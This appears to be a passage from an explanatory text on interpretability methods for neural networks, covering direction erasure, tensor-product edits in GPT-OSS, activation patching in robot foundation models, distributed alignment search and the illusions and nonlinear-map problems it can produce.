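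Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task. About a fifth of the connections were enough for 93.40% accuracy, and in this reduced network N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes. The output positions may still calculate the quotient once they have all three inputs. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the networks combine the inputs, and they claim only that the answer does not depend on the quotient found at the D token.

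### Erasing a direction

Patching a whole activation changes everything in it. To test a single direction d of length 1, researchers can erase it:

h′ = h − (h·d)d.

If the model uses a target stored along d, answers that depend on the target should become no better than guesses, while other answers should stay the same.

The result depends on the choice of d, as the earlier toy network with two stored numbers shows. Its activation was h = a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8), and the probe that recovered a had the weights (1, −0.75). Suppose the next layer uses only b, which it reads with the weights (0, 1.25). Erasing the direction (1, 0), along which the network wrote a, leaves (0, 0.8b), from which the next layer still gets b. Erasing the probe's direction leaves

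(b + 0.6a)(0.6, 0.8),

from which the next layer gets b + 0.6a. The output changes, and a researcher might conclude that the network uses a, although it never did.

Erasure can also miss information that a model uses. If another direction or token holds a copy, later layers may use that copy and still produce the right answer. Erasure, like blocking attention, can also put the network in a state that never occurs normally, which is why Darade and Thorat followed their ablations with patching.

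### Editing one part of a representation

A tensor product formula makes a more specific prediction. If an activation is a sum of filler-role pairs, researchers should be able to replace one pair and leave the others alone. To change the last letter of the list QMZ to U, they calculate

new activation = [QMZ] − W(f_Z ⊗ r₃) + W(f_U ⊗ r₃),

where [QMZ] is the network's own activation and the other two terms come from the fitted formula. The network should then behave as though the list had been QMU. McCoy and colleagues made such edits in their small letter networks, using the bidirectional roles they had fitted with DISCOVER, and the networks gave the intended output almost every time.

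They made similar edits at full stops in language models, but checked the effect only on a decoder they had trained themselves. In GPT-OSS, they edited the model's activations while it did arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks, and checked the model's own answers. They tried 31 kinds of edit, 100 times each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. The table shows some of the results.

| Edit | What changes | Accuracy (%) |
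|---|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | Filler | 97.8 |
| Replace a letter in a list in computer code | Filler | 99 |
| Replace the function that the code calls | Filler | 95 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | Role | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Role | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | Role | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | Role | 89.2 |

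For example, the answer to −2 + 3 × −4 is −14. After an edit that replaces 3 with 8, GPT-OSS should answer −34. Most of the results McCoy and colleagues describe in detail are above the average, so some other kinds of edit must have worked less well.

Editing a word's role might work by changing only the word's position in the sequence. To test this, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two positions but differ in how they change the grammar. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", moving "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" takes it from the fifth word to the eighth, and from a phrase about the subject to the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", the same move takes it from the object to a phrase about the object.

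If only word order mattered, the vectors for one edit should also work on the other sentence. For sentences with prepositional phrases like these, they worked at most 7% of the time, while the matching vectors worked at least 94% of the time. For sentences with relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", the mismatched vectors worked up to 61% of the time. Grammar therefore matters in both kinds of sentence, but in some sentences word order seems to be enough for many of the edits.

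### Where GPT-OSS keeps words and structure

The formula for GPT-OSS assumes that each token's activation encodes that token and all earlier ones. So to change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", McCoy and colleagues edited the activations at "spy" and every later token. They then repeated the edits at only the tokens whose word or role was meant to change.

These local edits worked almost as well as the full ones when they changed a filler. Later tokens still contained traces of "spy", but these had little effect on the answer. GPT-OSS seems to get a word's identity mainly from its own token. Accuracy fell substantially when the local edits changed a role. If researchers edit only the token "polite" so that it describes the subject, the other tokens still encode a sentence in which it describes the object, and the model often doesn't follow the edit. McCoy and colleagues conclude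 that information about structure is spread more widely across the tokens than information about word identity.

This is a reasonable conclusion about token positions, but the edits are little evidence about layers because they cover all of them at once. In the earliest layers, changing the vector at "spy" to one for "astronaut" is also close to changing the word in the prompt, so we would expect the model to respond. The edits of roles are more informative because GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to the residual stream, so any role information they change must come from the model's own processing.

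### A location shared by four tokens

Robot models provide a clearer case of information that several tokens hold jointly. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) studied three models that receive camera images and an instruction, such as "Pick up the apple", and control a robot arm. Each scene had one object on the left and one on the right, and the researchers also photographed it with the objects swapped. A patch scored 0 if it did not shift the robot's planned path toward the other object, and 1 if it shifted the path all the way to the one for that object.

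The experiment used three kinds of donor to find out what a patched activation carries. The table shows whether the robot should switch to the other object.

| What the activation carries | Donor requests the other object, objects swapped | Donor requests the other object, same scene | Donor requests the same object, objects swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the scene | Switch | Stay | Switch |
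| Which object to pick up | Switch | Switch | Stay |
| Where to reach | Stay | Switch | Switch |

A single donor could not show whether the activation carries the requested object or its location. With the donor in the middle column, for example, the robot should switch in either case.

In the early layers, the image tokens behaved as if they carried the layout, and the noun in the instruction as if it carried the requested object. In deeper layers, the text tokens carried the location. The text doesn't include the apple's location, so these tokens must have received it from the image.

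The researchers then looked for the smallest group of text tokens that, when patched, produced at least 75% of the effect of patching all 79 they considered. At layer 18 of the MolmoAct2 model, patching four tokens produced 89% of the effect. These were the noun, the full stop after the instruction, the word "The" that followed it, and "the" in the phrase "the current state of the robot". Leaving out any one of the four brought the effect below 75%. The next three layers needed groups of 10 or 11 tokens.

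Patching one token at a time can underestimate information spread across several tokens. If a later layer averaged the location over four tokens, patching one of them would move the path only a quarter of the way, and a researcher might wrongly dismiss each token. The search built up each group one token at a time, so other groups might work equally well. The paper says that patching shows where researchers can transfer information, but doesn't show that the information is only there.

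The researchers also tested a location by training a model to rely on it. In MolmoBot, the part that plans movements receives information from 36 layers, and patching had the strongest effect at layer 24. The researchers trained a version with only layers 23 to 25 connected, and its average success rate in simulated tasks was 46.7%, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they adapted the original to use only one layer, it reached 44.5% with layer 24 and 17.8% with layer 12. These results show that layer 24 provides most of the information the task requires, although a retrained model may use that information differently from the original.

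### Learning which direction to patch

In these experiments, researchers chose what to patch by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses training to find a part of the activation that corresponds to a variable in a proposed algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis.

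Suppose a network receives four items and must output "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. For AABB, both pairs match, so the answer is yes. For ABCC, the first pair doesn't match, so replacing the first result in the run on AABB with the one from ABCC should change the answer to no. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the part of the activation whose replacement has this effect.

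1. It rotates the activations from both runs, z = Qh, where Q is a matrix that preserves lengths and angles.
2. It replaces some entries of z in the first run with those from the second.
3. It rotates the result back and lets the network finish.
4. Gradient descent adjusts Q until the network's answers match those of the algorithm.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers must choose how many entries to replace, although a later version of DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

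Even a perfect alignment score can be misleading. The paper that introduced DAS found perfect alignments for simple equality and for a relation between the meanings of two words, but the apparent code for the relation could be split into codes for the individual words. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) adds that DAS assumes different variables occupy separate parts of the activation, which may not be true of real networks.

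### Dormant pathways

DAS chooses directions for their effect on the output, and a direction can have the right effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, explains the problem with a toy network. In a simple version of it, the network receives a number x, calculates three hidden values

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x),

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output is x, and the information reaches it only through h₃. The network never uses h₁, and h₂ is dormant: it affects the output, but it is always 0.

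A run with x = 0 has hidden values (0, 0, 0), and a donor run with x = 1 has (1, 0, 1). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 measures how far the two runs differ along it and adds that difference to the first run. The hidden values become (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as the donor's. But the patch leaves h₃, which normally carries x to the output, unchanged. It turns a difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in h₂, which is normally constant. The matching output therefore doesn't show that the network uses this direction to carry x.

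To check a direction, Makelov and colleagues propose removing the part of it that cannot affect the output and patching along the rest. Here only h₂ remains, and the two runs don't differ there, so the effect disappears. If the effect had stayed about the same, that would have been evidence that the model uses the direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions Makelov and colleagues observed in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network is still a valid counterexample, so the disagreement is mainly about how often real cases resemble it.

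### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general way to detect the problem. They compare the effect of patching along each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation, which requires no training. They prove that the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch if the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. The sum is exact in the toy network, where the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1) have effects of 1, −1 and 1, and patching the whole activation has an effect of 1.

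A direction can therefore have a larger effect than all the directions together only if the remaining directions have an opposing effect. A search that rewards larger effects favors such directions. In the toy network, the direction with the largest effect is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Its effect is 2.08, more than twice what the network itself produces.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same pattern in language models. They trained DAS with its usual loss, which rewards a higher probability for the donor's answer, on the last activation before the output. On a task about the sentiment of reviews, the learned direction had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of the whole activation in six small models. When they changed only the loss, so that training aimed to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. In earlier layers, the learned direction had a larger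 effect than the whole activation at most of the places they tested, including some where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Someone using DAS to locate information could therefore report a place whose information the network doesn't pass on.

Interchange intervention accuracy can miss the excess because it measures only whether the answer changes. The comparison with the whole activation would also miss the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the toy network, because that direction has the same effect as the whole activation. Only the check by Makelov and colleagues would detect it.

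### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, but causal abstraction, the idea behind it, permits any invertible map from activations to variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a restriction on the map, the method can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The theorem requires that different inputs always produce different activations, which is close to what Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models. It also requires that activations at every layer can produce every output, along with some milder conditions.

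The proof relies on the fact that an activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore treat every input separately and arrange the variables so that each swap produces the output the algorithm predicts. The agreement with the algorithm then comes from the map, much as a large probe's accuracy can come from memorizing a random tag for each word.

Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. On the four-item matching task, it reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The nonlinear map matched a simple algorithm with perfect accuracy to randomly initialized models of every size, and to a 410-million-parameter model at checkpoints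 from before it had learned the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained, and its score followed the model's own performance.

The choice of map also changed where the information appeared to be. With a linear map, the results of the two comparisons in the matching task were hard to manipulate in the network's third layer, but with the nonlinear map they were equally easy to manipulate in every layer.

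One reply is that the theorem only proves that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But their scores come from held-out examples, so the maps did generalize, at least to inputs of the same kind. The exception was an algorithm that stores the first item, for which accuracy stayed around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear map being too small.

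Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem but requires assuming that the network encodes its variables linearly. Hewitt and Liang, and Pimentel and colleagues, faced the same dilemma with probes, and some of the same remedies apply, such as comparing the network with one that has random weights.

### Is a fitted formula safer?

McCoy and colleagues point out that DAS trains directly on the results of interventions, while DISCOVER fits its formula only to reproduce activations, before any edits are made.

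The toy network shows why this could help. Activations for x = 0 and x = 1 differ by (1, 0, 1), so a formula fitted to them would add (1, 0, 1) when x changes from 0 to 1. It would leave h₂ unchanged, because h₂ is 0 in every example, and so could not activate the dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz's theory suggests a similar conclusion. They classify methods by their training objective, and an objective that ignores the effect of an intervention does not reward exaggerating that effect. For example, if every pair of prompts changes the activation along the same direction, patching along the difference of means has the same effect as patching the whole activation, again to a linear approximation.

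Some doubt remains because Tanyel and Ayvaz's theory covers patches along directions, whereas DISCOVER adds and subtracts fixed vectors at many tokens and layers at once. McCoy and colleagues also chose the role scheme for their GPT-OSS edits by its effect on the output. They used the one of five schemes that had best preserved the model's answers when they replaced its activations with the formula's. This leaves some room for overfitting, though far less than training a rotation does.

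A more serious concern is that the formula's vectors may be cleaner than the real activations, as the experiments on full stops suggested. If later tokens store "spy" only weakly, or only in some sentences, an edit could insert a strong, consistent representation of "astronaut" there. The model's answer would then show that it can use information stored at those tokens, but not that it normally does.

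Researchers could test this with ordinary patching. They would run GPT-OSS on the sentence with "astronaut" and copy its real activations into the run with "spy" at the same tokens and layers. They would then compare the resulting change in the model's scores for each answer with the change from the formula's edit. If the edit had a much larger effect than the real activations, it would have the same problem as DAS.
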